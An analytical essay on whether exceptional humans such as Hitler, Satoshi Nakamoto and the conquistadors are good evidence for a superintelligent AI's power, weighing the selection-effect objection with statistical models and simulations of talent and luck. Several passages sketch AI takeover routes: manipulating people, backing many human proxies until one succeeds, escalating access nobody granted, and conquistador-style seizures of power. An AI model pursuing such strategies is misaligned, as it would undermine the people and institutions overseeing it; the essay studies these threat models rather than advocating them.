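# Exceptional humans as evidence about superintelligent AI, and the selection-effect objection

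## The argument from exceptional people to superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of cognitive work. No such system exists to study, so many people who try to estimate what one could do reason from the closest comparison they have, exceptionally talented humans. Einstein, Napoleon and the founders of great companies achieved results far out of proportion to any visible difference between their brains and other people's. The reasoning goes that if a mind only a little better than average can do that much, a far better mind could do far more.

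The blogger Scott Alexander uses the argument in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers. He cites Hitler, who used oratory and a feel for his listeners' prejudices to take over a continent, as an example of how an AI might manipulate people. To show how an AI with only an Internet connection might gain resources, he cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified designer of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire by posting a design to a cryptography forum and keeping a store of the currency. Alexander calls the two cases lower bounds on what a superintelligence could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has made a similar argument from the conquistadors.

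### Ability, outcome and power

The word "intelligence" can mean a trait or the results of that trait, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing the two. *Ability* here means cognitive skill measured or judged separately from the success it should explain, for example by a test at age 13 or by an instructor assessing a young officer before his first campaign. An *outcome* is what a person achieved, such as battles won, territory gained, income or a company's value. *Power* is the capacity to get one's way against resistance, through resources, office, force or followers.

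Intelligence, achievement and power often don't go together. The investor Paul Graham remarks in *Beyond Smart* that universities and research labs hold many genuinely smart people who don't achieve very much. An heir to a throne has power before he has achieved anything, whatever his ability.

Comparisons of ability also need a unit, usually the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. American IQ tests commonly set the average at 100 and the SD at 15, so a score of 130 is 2 SD above average, and about 1 person in 44 scores higher. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) warn against applying this unit to machines, because an IQ score only gives a person's standing within some group of people, and some machines may perform many orders of magnitude better than others. A phrase like "10 SD above the human average"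 is therefore more a figure of speech than a measurement.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human minds differ little from one another, compared with how much they differ from animal minds or from possible machine minds.
2. Those small differences in ability have produced huge differences in achievement and power.
3. An AI system may exceed the best humans by more than the best humans exceed the average.
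4. So the gap in power between such a system and humanity would be larger still.

Alexander states a strong form of the third premise when he writes that superintelligences will be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot. Only the second premise can be tested against history, and it requires that ability caused the gap. The conclusion also requires an assumption missing from the list, that the advantages ability brings within the human range continue beyond it.

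### Possibility and slope

Two different arguments share these premises. The *possibility version* claims only that a few people have overcome many, so a superintelligence could too. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, names Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte and argues that "if he could do it so can an ASI!" (artificial superintelligence). The *slope version* claims that more intelligence reliably yields more power. The slope is the amount by which the expected outcome changes when ability rises by one unit and all else stays the same, and this version works only if the slope is large.

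The selection-effect objection is that Hitler, Einstein and Nakamoto appear in the argument because they succeeded. The argument leaves out equally gifted agitators whose parties folded and programmers whose currencies nobody adopted. Famous people's success depends on luck, allies, armies and institutions that other people built, as well as on ability, and choosing cases by their success makes it likely that most of these factors favoured them. A reader's comment under *The Futility of Intelligence*, another LessWrong post, illustrates this with equally competent generals who fight evenly matched battles. One in sixteen will win four in a row, and he will credit his own genius. The general statistical pattern is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to be less extreme in the traits that helped cause it.

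For the slope version this is serious. Suppose that an outcome is the sum of two parts:

outcome = b × ability + everything else

where b is the slope. Someone who compares a conqueror with an average man, and credits the whole gap between them to ability, arrives at

estimated slope = b + (gap in everything else ÷ gap in ability)

In an invented example, a conqueror is 2 SD above average in ability and ends up with 100 more units of power than the average man. Crediting all of it to ability gives a slope of 50 units per SD. But if 80 of those units came from an inherited army and a rival's well-timed death, the true slope is 10. For an AI system at 10 SD, the first slope gives a lead of 500 units and the second gives 100. The error grows with the distance of the extrapolation, which is long when the argument goes from exceptional people to superintelligence.

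The selection-effect objection is weaker against the possibility version of the argument, because one real case is enough to support it, however that case came to anyone's notice. But the case shows only what ability achieved together with the person's luck and starting position. Similarly, a lottery win shows that a ticket can make someone rich, but it isn't a reason to expect to get rich by buying one.

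*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers this objection. It accepts that most people with such ambitions fail, but proposes that an AI could back many human proxies at once and concentrate its effort on those who make progress. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred of them give about a 63% chance of at least one success. However, the plan requires that a failed attempt not prevent later ones. Lenin could survive his failures in exile, but an AI whose first attempt is discovered may not get a second. The dispute then depends on how many attempts the AI gets rather than how clever it is, and the lives of exceptional people provide little evidence about the number of attempts.

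Writers easily slip from one version to the other. Alexander's "lower bound" fits the possibility version if it is about what a superintelligence *can* do. But in the same passage he asks why anyone should *expect* superintelligences to do worse than far less skilled humans. Expectations concern the typical case, and most gifted orators do not take over a continent.

### The village idiot and Einstein

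The first premise is usually illustrated with a diagram, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, describes in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In everyday life, he writes, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He draws a longer line, with mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long empty stretch to their right. He calls the distance between the village idiot and Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs", since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky did not know what to say, because he had been imagining planet-sized computers at that end.

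In his FAQ, Alexander illustrates the two pictures with made-up numbers and warns that real IQ does not work this way. On the everyday scale, a chimp scores 30, the village idiot 60, an average human 100 and Einstein 200. On a scale based on evolution and neuroscience, the chimp scores 60, the village idiot 90, the average human 98 and Einstein 100. He prefers the second scale because the step from early rat-like creatures to chimps took about fifty million years and major changes to the brain, the step from chimps to humans took about five million years and minor changes, and the step from an average human to Einstein took only ordinary variation, with no further evolution.

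Both writers drew the scale mainly to make a point about timing. If the human range is narrow, AI may cross it quickly, with little warning between the level of a dull person and that of a genius. The scale also matters to the argument from exceptional people, because the narrower the human range, the more each unit of ability seems to achieve. On the everyday scale, the gap between an average person and Einstein is 100 points, and the gap between a chimp and an average person is 70. On the revised scale, the gaps are 2 points and 38. If we credit Einstein's physics to his ability and use the chimp-to-human gap as the unit, the same physics implies about 27 times as much achievement per unit of ability on the revised scale as on the everyday one.

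Whether the human range is narrow depends on what the scale measures. One reader, in the discussion *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, thought Yudkowsky had undersold his case, since mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. That suggestion undermines the scale, because a scale that puts a mouse next to Einstein measures something real about anatomy but very little about what either of them can do.

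Alexander later raised doubts in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, based on data about game-playing programs gathered by Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs also improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo. If the range of human ability were narrow, programs should have passed through it quickly. Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations keep entering the human genome, so people can vary widely in performance even if improving on the best brains is very hard. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse without showing anyone how to build a better one. Alexander also considers the possibility that human variation is enormous. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread about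 as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimp's. He offers this only as a very weak proxy.

Chess is a single skill that poorly represents the whole mind, so the data do not refute the scale. They do show that being close together in brain design does not imply being close together in performance, and the first premise depends on closeness in performance. If Hofstadter was right that the human range is wide, then large differences in achievement come from large differences in ability, and each unit of ability produced less achievement than Yudkowsky's picture suggests.

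### A country of geniuses

A second picture compares advanced AI to many geniuses rather than one. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, it becomes wrong at some point to think of an advanced AI system as one human genius, because it is more like "a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses in various fields", who would coordinate perfectly and share information instantly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a milder version in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each far abler than any statesman, technologist or Nobel laureate. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that such a country in a data center may be the most serious national security threat in a century.

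The hive and the country add numbers and coordination to individual ability, so different precedents are relevant. Napoleon's career, however one reads it, is evidence about one able man leading other people's institutions, and is little guide to what a million copies of him could do if they never quarrelled. An actual country, or a firm, would be the better human comparison for Amodei's country.

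In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei applies the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input, to intelligence. He finds it implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, but he expects the truth to be messy and to vary by task and field. On that view, the returns need not be high everywhere, and they may differ between proving theorems and winning wars.

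### When intelligence means success

In May 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on how to define intelligence, a problem that comes before any of this evidence. Patel (2026) recounts being asked what intelligence is and answering that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other man replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

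The argument is circular if "intelligent" means "good at getting what one wants". The second premise is then true by definition, and no biography could count for or against it. Nor could anyone establish the third premise by pointing to an AI system's mathematics or code. They would first have to know that the system gets its way in the world, which is what the argument is meant to show. Patel considers a narrower definition, roughly skill with abstract concepts. This makes the third premise look plausible but puts the second in doubt, because the most powerful people are not the best at that skill. "The physicists are not running the world", he writes. Using the broad definition for the second premise and the narrow one for the third would give "intelligent" two different meanings in the same argument.

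Patel's answer echoes a well-known definition by Legg and Hutter, who wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their full version escapes the Stalin problem, at a price. They score an agent π by the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes that environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Luck averages out because V is an expected value, and the advantage of a good starting position in any one environment averages out because the sum covers so many. Stalin's career is one outcome in one environment, so neither luck nor starting position has averaged out. In their earlier paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*,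 Legg and Hutter had already declined to count the ability to deal with "one fixed and known environment" as intelligence. They also note that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

However, no one can apply the formula to a historical figure, or compute it exactly for anything, because no procedure can find K in general. Its weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the preference for simple ones. Other definitions treat Stalin's case differently. One that Legg and Hutter reprint in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally, which would give a ruler less credit for winning with a huge army than for winning the same victory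 with a small one. Researchers are still proposing alternatives, as the survey in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) illustrates.

The argument needs a way to measure ability without using the outcome, but it doesn't need a final definition of intelligence. Another comment under *The Futility of Intelligence* shows how the word can then be informative. "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out the explanations that he had overwhelming numbers, better weapons or a run of luck. The claim is informative only if somebody has checked those other explanations.

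### Authority and trust

Patel also argues that people in the real world become powerful mostly because many others trust them, accept their authority and so work with them. He gives the example of Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading on this point because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and rewarded it alone. He suspects that extreme power correlates even more weakly with abstract intelligence than with height, though he gives no figures.

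In Patel's account, intelligence still matters, but mainly at the level of groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that individual IQ correlates only modestly with individual income, while national IQ correlates strongly with national outcomes. On this reading, smarter societies save more and cooperate more, and so can build things like semiconductors. The correlation between countries is hard to interpret, though, because wealth also buys the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Patel illustrates the difference between individuals and nations with Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. He therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

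*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a LessWrong essay, describes a mechanism consistent with both Patel's view and his critics'. Much human power is "keyholder" power, which comes from access that others have granted. A billionaire can move money because banks have set up their systems to respond to his signature, and a president has power because officials obey whoever holds the office. The essay treats intelligence as the skill of getting access that nobody granted, as a hacker does. It suggests that a superintelligence could do this on a grand scale, but expresses doubt that any individual human has ever made such a drastic jump.

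Yudkowsky had answered part of Patel's case nearly two decades earlier. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), he complained that people say success takes more than intelligence "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". Brains also do the persuading and winning of trust, and a machine might learn to do both. AISafety.info extends this argument to courage and determination, which AI developers could also increase. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but it widens "intelligence" to include every mental trait that helps a person succeed, which is close to the definition under which Stalin counts as a genius.

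Yudkowsky's main evidence in that essay is the human species, which reached the moon despite having no claws or armour. Some of Patel's readers likewise said that the right comparison for a superintelligence is humans and lions, and that differences among humans are irrelevant. This comparison doesn't depend on selecting famous individuals, but it compares whole populations. Grace has argued that shared knowledge explains much of the human advantage, and Alexander grants in his FAQ that a pack of lions would kill a lone human without tools. He answers that a superintelligence, unlike that human, would have access to all of human technology.

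In the most direct reply to Patel, a reader wrote that extreme power doesn't select for the very highest intelligence, but that this "doesn't mean intelligence isn't a strong input". Other traits, such as charisma and a taste for risk, also count. The logic is sound, just as height matters in basketball even though the best player in the world is seldom the tallest, since short men rarely play professionally. As a test, the reader asked whether Trump would get more of what he wants with 10 more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. A second reader disagreed on the first question, arguing that 10 more points would have made Trump far worse at winning power because he would have stopped to think.

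## How selecting winners distorts estimates of what ability does

How much the selection-effect objection matters depends on how closely success follows ability. A simple statistical model gives the exact relationship. It also shows that correcting for selection in only one place can make an estimate worse.

### The linear model

Measure ability and outcome in SDs from the average, and let r be the correlation between them. If r is 0, a person's ability is no help in predicting the outcome, and if r is 1 it settles the outcome exactly. The earlier two-part sum then becomes

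outcome = r × ability + everything else

"Everything else" averages zero, is unrelated to ability, and follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), as ability does. Since outcomes have an SD of 1, everything else must have an SD of √(1 − r²). In these units, the slope is r.

If ability and success correlate at r = 0.3, everything else has an SD of 0.95, so people of equal ability have outcomes almost as varied as those of the whole population. The value 0.3 is only an illustration, and measured correlations vary with the test and the kind of success.

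Someone picked for achieving a one-in-a-million outcome, which is 4.75 SD above average, has an expected ability of 0.3 × 4.75 = 1.43 SD. About 8% of people are at least that able, and if ability were IQ, the score would be 121. Individual winners vary around this expected value with an SD of 0.95, so roughly one in fifteen is less able than the average person. Conversely, someone with one-in-a-million ability has an expected outcome of 1.43 SD, which is a good career but far short of building an empire.

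Which of the two quantities is less extreme depends on which one you start from. The LessWrong post *How much do you believe your results* explains this with imaginary medical trials. The true quality of the treatments has an SD of 1, and each trial adds random error, also with an SD of 1. A treatment of quality 2 will on average show a result of 2. But a treatment that shows a result of 4 has an expected quality of only 2, because a result that high usually requires both a good treatment and a lucky trial. The line of best fit for predicting results from quality therefore differs from the line for predicting quality from results.

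*Why the tails come apart*, an earlier LessWrong post, notes that the tennis players with the fastest serves on record weren't the best players of their time. The post also makes a common mistake, concluding that someone 4 SD above the mean on a factor that explains half the variation in an outcome can expect an outcome 2 SD above the mean. The share of variation explained is r², so r is about 0.71 and the expected outcome is 2.8 SD above the mean. A comment under *How much do you believe your results* corrects the mistake.

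Patel remarks that the physicists are not running the world. The linear model predicts this with r = 0.3, and it would surprise only someone who thought r was close to 1.

### Two separate mistakes

People who reason from winners can overestimate how able the winners were, and they can also overestimate how much greater ability improves outcomes. These mistakes are easy to confuse because both come from ignoring the other causes of success.

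Suppose a conqueror's outcome was one in a million, or 4.75 SD above average, and the true slope of outcome on ability is 0.3. One biographer assumes that the conqueror's ability was also one in a million and credits the whole outcome to it, so he estimates a slope of 4.75 ÷ 4.75 = 1. A second biographer finds good evidence about the conqueror's youth and correctly puts his ability at 1.43 SD. If she also credits the whole outcome to ability, she estimates a slope of 4.75 ÷ 1.43 = 3.3. Although she got the conqueror's ability right, her estimate is eleven times the true slope, while the first biographer's is about three times.

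But ability contributed very little to this outcome. Of the 4.75 SD, the conqueror's ability accounts for 0.3 × 1.43 = 0.43 SD on average, and everything else accounts for the other 4.32. The second biographer's method gives a slope of 1/r when the true slope is r, so it exaggerates the effect of ability more when ability matters less. If r were 0.1, her estimate would be 100 times too high.

Learning that a famous conqueror was merely bright may not strengthen the argument from exceptional people. His small advantage may have made a large difference, but we would also expect this finding if the advantage did little and he was mostly lucky.

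Estimating the slope requires including people who did not win. In a population of a million, about 77,000 people are at least as able as the expected one-in-a-million winner, and their average outcome is 0.56 SD above the mean. A historian could get the slope right by studying all of them, or by following a group chosen for its ability before anyone knew how its members would turn out.

The slope equals r only because everything else in the model is unrelated to ability. If able children also tend to have rich parents, r includes some of the effect of their parents' money, so it is higher than the slope.

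Even a modest slope can greatly raise the odds of an extreme outcome. With r = 0.3, a person 2 SD above average in ability is about twenty times as likely as an average person to reach a one-in-a-million outcome. The chance is still only about 1 in 150,000, so an able person should not expect such extraordinary success.

### When the top performers are less able than the next rank

In the linear model, a better outcome always means higher expected ability, if only slightly, provided luck has the same spread for everybody. *How much do you believe your results* also considers a second set of trials whose random error has an SD of 3 instead of 1. These noisy trials produce nearly all of the best results, although their treatments are no better. Expected quality is a tenth of the result for a noisy trial, compared with half for a trial with an error SD of 1.

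If nobody can tell which trials were noisy, a higher result can imply lower expected quality. Using the post's numbers and an equal mix of the two kinds of trial, a result of 2.5 implies an expected quality of about 0.64, while a result of 4.5 implies only 0.52, because almost every result that high comes from a noisy trial. Competition has a similar effect. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which firms differ in both their average performance and its variability. When very many firms compete, the winner is probably the one with the most variable results, whatever its average. A reckless strategy usually fails, but the few firms that succeed with it finish first.

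Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, study a different source of unreliable success, in which one success makes the next more likely. According to a summary on the health site The Doctor Will See You Now, their simulation had five million players, each playing 50 rounds. Before the game, each player drew a level of skill and a level of dependency, meaning how strongly one round affected the next. The most successful players were less skilled on average than those just below them.

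In an extreme case, a player of average skill has a 50% chance of winning the first of 50 rounds, and every later round copies that result. He therefore has a 50% chance of a perfect score. A much better player, with an 80% chance in each round and no dependency between rounds, has about 1 chance in 70,000 of winning all 50, so a perfect score is evidence of high dependency. She will usually win about 40 rounds, and that score is evidence of skill because the first player can only win all or none.

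Liu and Tsay explain that the result requires dependency to vary more from case to case than skill does. The evaluator must also not know how strong the dependency is. The pattern changes when everyone faces the same strong feedback. *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, a later paper by Denrell and Liu, models products that consumers choose partly for quality and partly for popularity. A poor product with early luck reaches a middling market share, and a good product without early luck ends up just below it, so expected quality falls in the middle of the range. Only products with both quality and early luck reach the top, where quality is high again. Denrell and Liu found this pattern among action and adventure films, whose average audience ratings rose with sales, then fell, then rose again. They found no such dip among dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas.

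Liu and Tsay use pop charts to illustrate the 2012 model. Among 8,297 acts in the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008, those that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak only between 40 and 45. Acts that reached positions 22 to 30 had the best prospects for their next single. *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy*, an article from their university, Warwick Business School, adds the example of Microsoft, which got an early break through an introduction to IBM's chairman. The chart data are much better evidence than this anecdote, since nobody has compared the ability of Microsoft's founders with that of the founders who came second. But the chart data track later success and include no separate measure of ability.

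Feedback is plausible for conquerors and founders, since one victory brings tribute and recruits for the next. Its strength probably also differs between settings. A conqueror in a loosely held empire may gain much more from his first victory than one who faces a line of fortresses. If so, exceptional ability is hardest to infer from the most extreme careers. But Denrell and Liu's result concerns the first mistake, not the second. In their game, more skilled players do better on average, and the low skill of the top scorers doesn't show how much better.

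### A simulation of talent and luck

In *Talent vs Luck* (2018), the physicists Pluchino and Rapisarda and the economist Biondo claimed that luck matters more than talent in reaching very high levels of success. Their evidence is a simulation of 1,000 people over 40-year careers. Each person has a fixed talent between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.6 and an SD of 0.1. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital and stays in one place on a square map, while 500 events, half lucky and half unlucky, move around at random.

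Capital changes only when an event reaches a person. The rules for each half-year are:

- If a lucky event arrives, the person's capital doubles with a probability equal to his talent.
- If an unlucky event arrives, his capital halves, whatever his talent.
- If nothing arrives, his capital stays the same.

In a typical run, the richest 20 people held 44% of the capital, and almost half the population finished with less than they started with. The richest person had 2,560 units and a talent of 0.61, barely above average, while the most talented person, at 0.89, finished with 0.625 units. Over 100 runs, the largest fortune, 40,960 units, went to someone with a talent of 0.6048. Over 10,000 runs, the winners' talent averaged 0.667.

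Much of this follows from the simulation's rules. Talent only helps people convert lucky events into gains. A person 2 SD above average in talent converts 80% of them, and an average person converts 60%. In the typical run, people met an average of 1.35 lucky events per career, so the extra talent was worth about a quarter of one doubling of capital. The luckiest person met ten, enough to multiply his capital by up to a thousand. Because luck varied much more than talent, it was bound to decide who came first.

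In the simulation, talent also gives no protection against losses. Pluchino and colleagues defend this with the examples of car accidents and sudden illness, but an able person can foresee some other misfortunes, such as a bad investment or an ambush. The simulated people can't look for opportunities either, because their positions are fixed, yet the paper advises people to meet others and try many things to increase their chances of being lucky.

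The paper's strongest claim, that luck matters more than talent, also has a statistical problem. Pluchino and colleagues cite as proof the bell curve of the winners' talents, which peaks at a medium-high level and then falls. But the curve falls mainly because very talented people are rare. Only about 2% of the population has a talent above 0.8. Dividing the winners' curve by the population's curve gives a person's chance of winning at each level of talent, and that chance rises with talent over almost the whole range. Someone with a talent of 0.8 is about three times as likely to finish first as someone with a talent of 0.6. Pluchino and colleagues recognise this distinction themselves, writing that a talented individual has the better chance in advance, but moderately gifted people win more often because there are so many more of them.

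The simulation's result is close to that of the linear model. The person who comes first among 1,000 is typically about 3.2 SD above average in outcome, and the winners in the simulation were 0.67 SD above average in talent, which corresponds to an r of about 0.2. The simulation shows that an r of this size is enough to produce very unequal fortunes and winners with unremarkable talent, but only data on real careers can show whether they have an r of 0.2.

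How much talent matters in a simulation depends on the rules. Furtado (2020), in *Contributions of Talent, Perspective, Context and Luck to Success*, simulated 100,000 six-player games of the board game Risk. Each player's talent was one of three strategies, drawn at random. If strategy made no difference, each strategy would win about a third of the games. Blitz, which concentrates a player's armies on one target, won 52,563, while the other two won 25,346 and 22,091. Blitz players won about 26% of their games, roughly twice the rate of the others, but still lost most of them. Talent matters more here partly because Furtado's three strategies differ so much from one another.

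A record of success, however long, can't always show whether it came from talent or accumulated luck. Imagined draws from an urn and tosses of a coin show why. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and you repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. If red counts as success, each success raises the chance of the next, and nobody has any talent. The coin's chance of heads is picked at random between 0 and 1 and then stays fixed, as constant talent would. Both procedures produce every sequence of successes and failures with exactly the same probability, so two successes in a row have a chance of 1/3 in either case. Telling the two explanations apart takes a separate measure of ability, or an experiment that changes someone's early luck.

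### Small advantages that multiply

The linear model adds its causes together, but in many kinds of work they may multiply. This is the best reason to think that small differences in ability could produce enormous differences in outcome. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, counted scientists' publications and found that some produced new work at least fifty times as fast as others. People don't differ that much in running speed or rate of speech. Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, later campaigned for eugenics. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a post by an ecologist, finds roots of those views in the 1957 paper, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

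Zener (1968) describes a typical distribution from Shockley's laboratories. Over four years more than a third of the staff published nothing, and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers. From the shape of such distributions Shockley inferred that output is the product of several nearly independent factors:

output = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × … × F₈

Stanford's *How to publish* lists eight things a researcher must do: think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight will publish about 25 times as much (1.5⁸). A fifty-fold gap requires a 63% advantage at each.

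Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The sum of many independent terms is roughly normal, so output follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very high values. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on such processes, points out that if talent simply followed a bell curve, the most prolific scientists would have to be many standard deviations above average. If the factors multiply, those scientists could just be good at all of them.

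The selection problem remains in this model. If the eight factors vary equally (in logarithms), each has a correlation of 1/√8, or about 0.35, with the logarithm of output. A scientist with one-in-a-million output is then expected to be 1.68 SD above average on each factor, which is about the top 5%. Crediting all of his papers to his ability to choose problems would greatly overstate that ability's effect, because a colleague who matched him in it but was average in the other seven factors would publish far less.

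Supporters and critics of the argument from exceptional people can both use Shockley's model. A mind that was 50% better on all eight factors would produce 25 times as much, but only about 3.4 times as much if it were better on just three. And if any factor is close to zero, for example because nobody will let the researcher into a laboratory, excellence in the others hardly helps. Under this model, the strength of the argument therefore depends on how many of the factors are abilities and how many are controlled by other people.

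A low correlation between ability and output doesn't imply that ability has a small effect. Suppose that output is the product of several factors, and that 1 SD of ability raises one of them by 50%. Each additional SD then raises output by 50%, however much the other factors vary. More variation in those factors lowers the correlation because it makes ability a poorer guide to who comes out on top.

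The long tail by itself is weak evidence that the factors are talents. Pluchino and colleagues got a similar inequality from repeated doubling and halving that depended mostly on luck. The Incidental Economist, a blog on health research, describes Shockley's factors as speculation. We can't tell from publication counts alone whether a prolific scientist was better at eight tasks or lucky in eight ways.

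### Biases that make ability look too weak

A critic who distrusts famous winners as evidence can make the opposite mistake and underestimate the effect of ability. The most common reason is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when the people studied differ little in the trait. If the correlation between ability and outcome is 0.3 in the whole population, it is only about 0.10 among the top 1% in ability. The slope is unchanged, so an extra standard deviation (SD) of ability still brings an extra 0.3 SD of outcome. The correlation falls because ability varies so little within this group that other factors account for nearly all the variation in outcomes.

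Prominent writers have claimed that cognitive ability has no relationship with differences in skill among experts. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, reply that studies often fail to detect one because of an extreme form of range restriction that particularly affects expert samples. Competitive careers create such samples automatically. Liu and Tsay describe March's study of school superintendents in Wisconsin, whose chances of promotion or dismissal hardly differed from one person to the next. March attributed this to several rounds of selection, which had left only skilled people who were very much alike. This does not imply that a person with no administrative skill would have done equally well.

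*Ludometrics* (Gilbert and Wells, 2018) defines the luck in a game by how little one learns about a player's results from knowing who the player is. By this definition, luck depends on the population of players as well as the rules, so a game will appear to be mostly luck if all its players have similar skill. Online games often match opponents so closely that everyone wins about half the time, and someone who saw only those results might take the games for coin tosses. A match between a professional and a beginner would correct that impression. Comparing generals only with the generals they fought can hide the effect of skill in the same way.

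Choosing people by outcome instead of ability does more damage, because it distorts the slope itself. With r = 0.3, comparing people in the top 1% of outcomes with one another would give a slope of about 0.03. The second biographer, who compared one winner with the average man, got 3.3. Both methods measure ability correctly, yet their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, and the true slope lies between them. Selection on outcomes can therefore favour the argument from exceptional people or count against it, depending on the comparison.

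Measurement error also weakens correlations. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* found that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker's contextual performance, meaning conduct such as helping colleagues, correlated at only 0.43. Random error of that size in an outcome multiplies its correlation with ability by the square root of 0.43, or about 0.66, so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.2. Random error in the outcome doesn't change the slope in raw units, but random error in the measure of ability reduces both the slope and the correlation.

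Researchers can correct for random error when they know how large it is. But the errors in most judgements about historical figures aren't random, so this correction doesn't suit them. A biographer who already knows that a general won will tend to find brilliance in his early letters, which makes the connection between ability and success look stronger than it is.

The last bias can make two helpful traits seem to trade off against each other. Suppose that intelligence and boldness are unrelated in the population and that success depends equally on both and on nothing else. Among the most successful 1%, the correlation between them is then about −0.8, because someone low in one trait can get into this group only by being exceptionally high in the other. Statisticians call this collider bias because the two causes "collide" in the result used for selection. Its size depends on how much of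 success the two traits explain. If each has a correlation of only 0.3 with success and luck accounts for most of the rest, the correlation between the traits in the top 1% shrinks to about −0.09.

Selecting only winners can distort studies of elite performers. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) note in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* that for decades, research on performance in science, music, sport and chess relied mainly on young and sub-elite performers. In those groups, strong early performance and more practice in the discipline generally predict better performance later. A study of world champions alone could find that these relationships are weaker or reversed even if both factors help, because a champion who showed little early promise must have had some other advantage to become a champion.

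Collider bias may also explain the reply to Patel that Trump would have been less powerful with 10 more IQ points, because he would have stopped to think. Hesitation may really grow with intelligence, but someone who formed that impression by comparing famous politicians would have found the same pattern even if the two traits were unrelated in everyone else.

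## Conquerors of Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean ports as case histories

Conquerors look like ideal cases for the argument from exceptional people because a few hundred of them sometimes came to rule millions. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) draws lessons about AI from Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. He was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it first became stronger than everyone else combined. He wrote the essay from Wikipedia articles and warned readers that he was not a historian. The force sizes he gives are close to the usual figures, but one of his timelines is wrong.

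### The three conquests

Cortés sailed from Cuba in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and a few cannons, defying the island's governor. The Aztec empire had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, had over 200,000 by Kokotajlo's figure, though some historians put it far lower. On the way inland Cortés fought some peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule, above all the Tlaxcalans. In the traditional account, which Kokotajlo follows, he then took the emperor Montezuma hostage and ruled through him. When the governor sent a force twice as large as Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city, inflicting heavy losses. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and Tenochtitlan fell that August.

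Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. An epidemic had recently swept the empire, and Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro promised peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue at the meeting, captured him and gave orders through him for months. He then killed Atahualpa, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. A puppet ruler, Manco Inca, later escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city. The Spaniards did not control the whole region until 1572.

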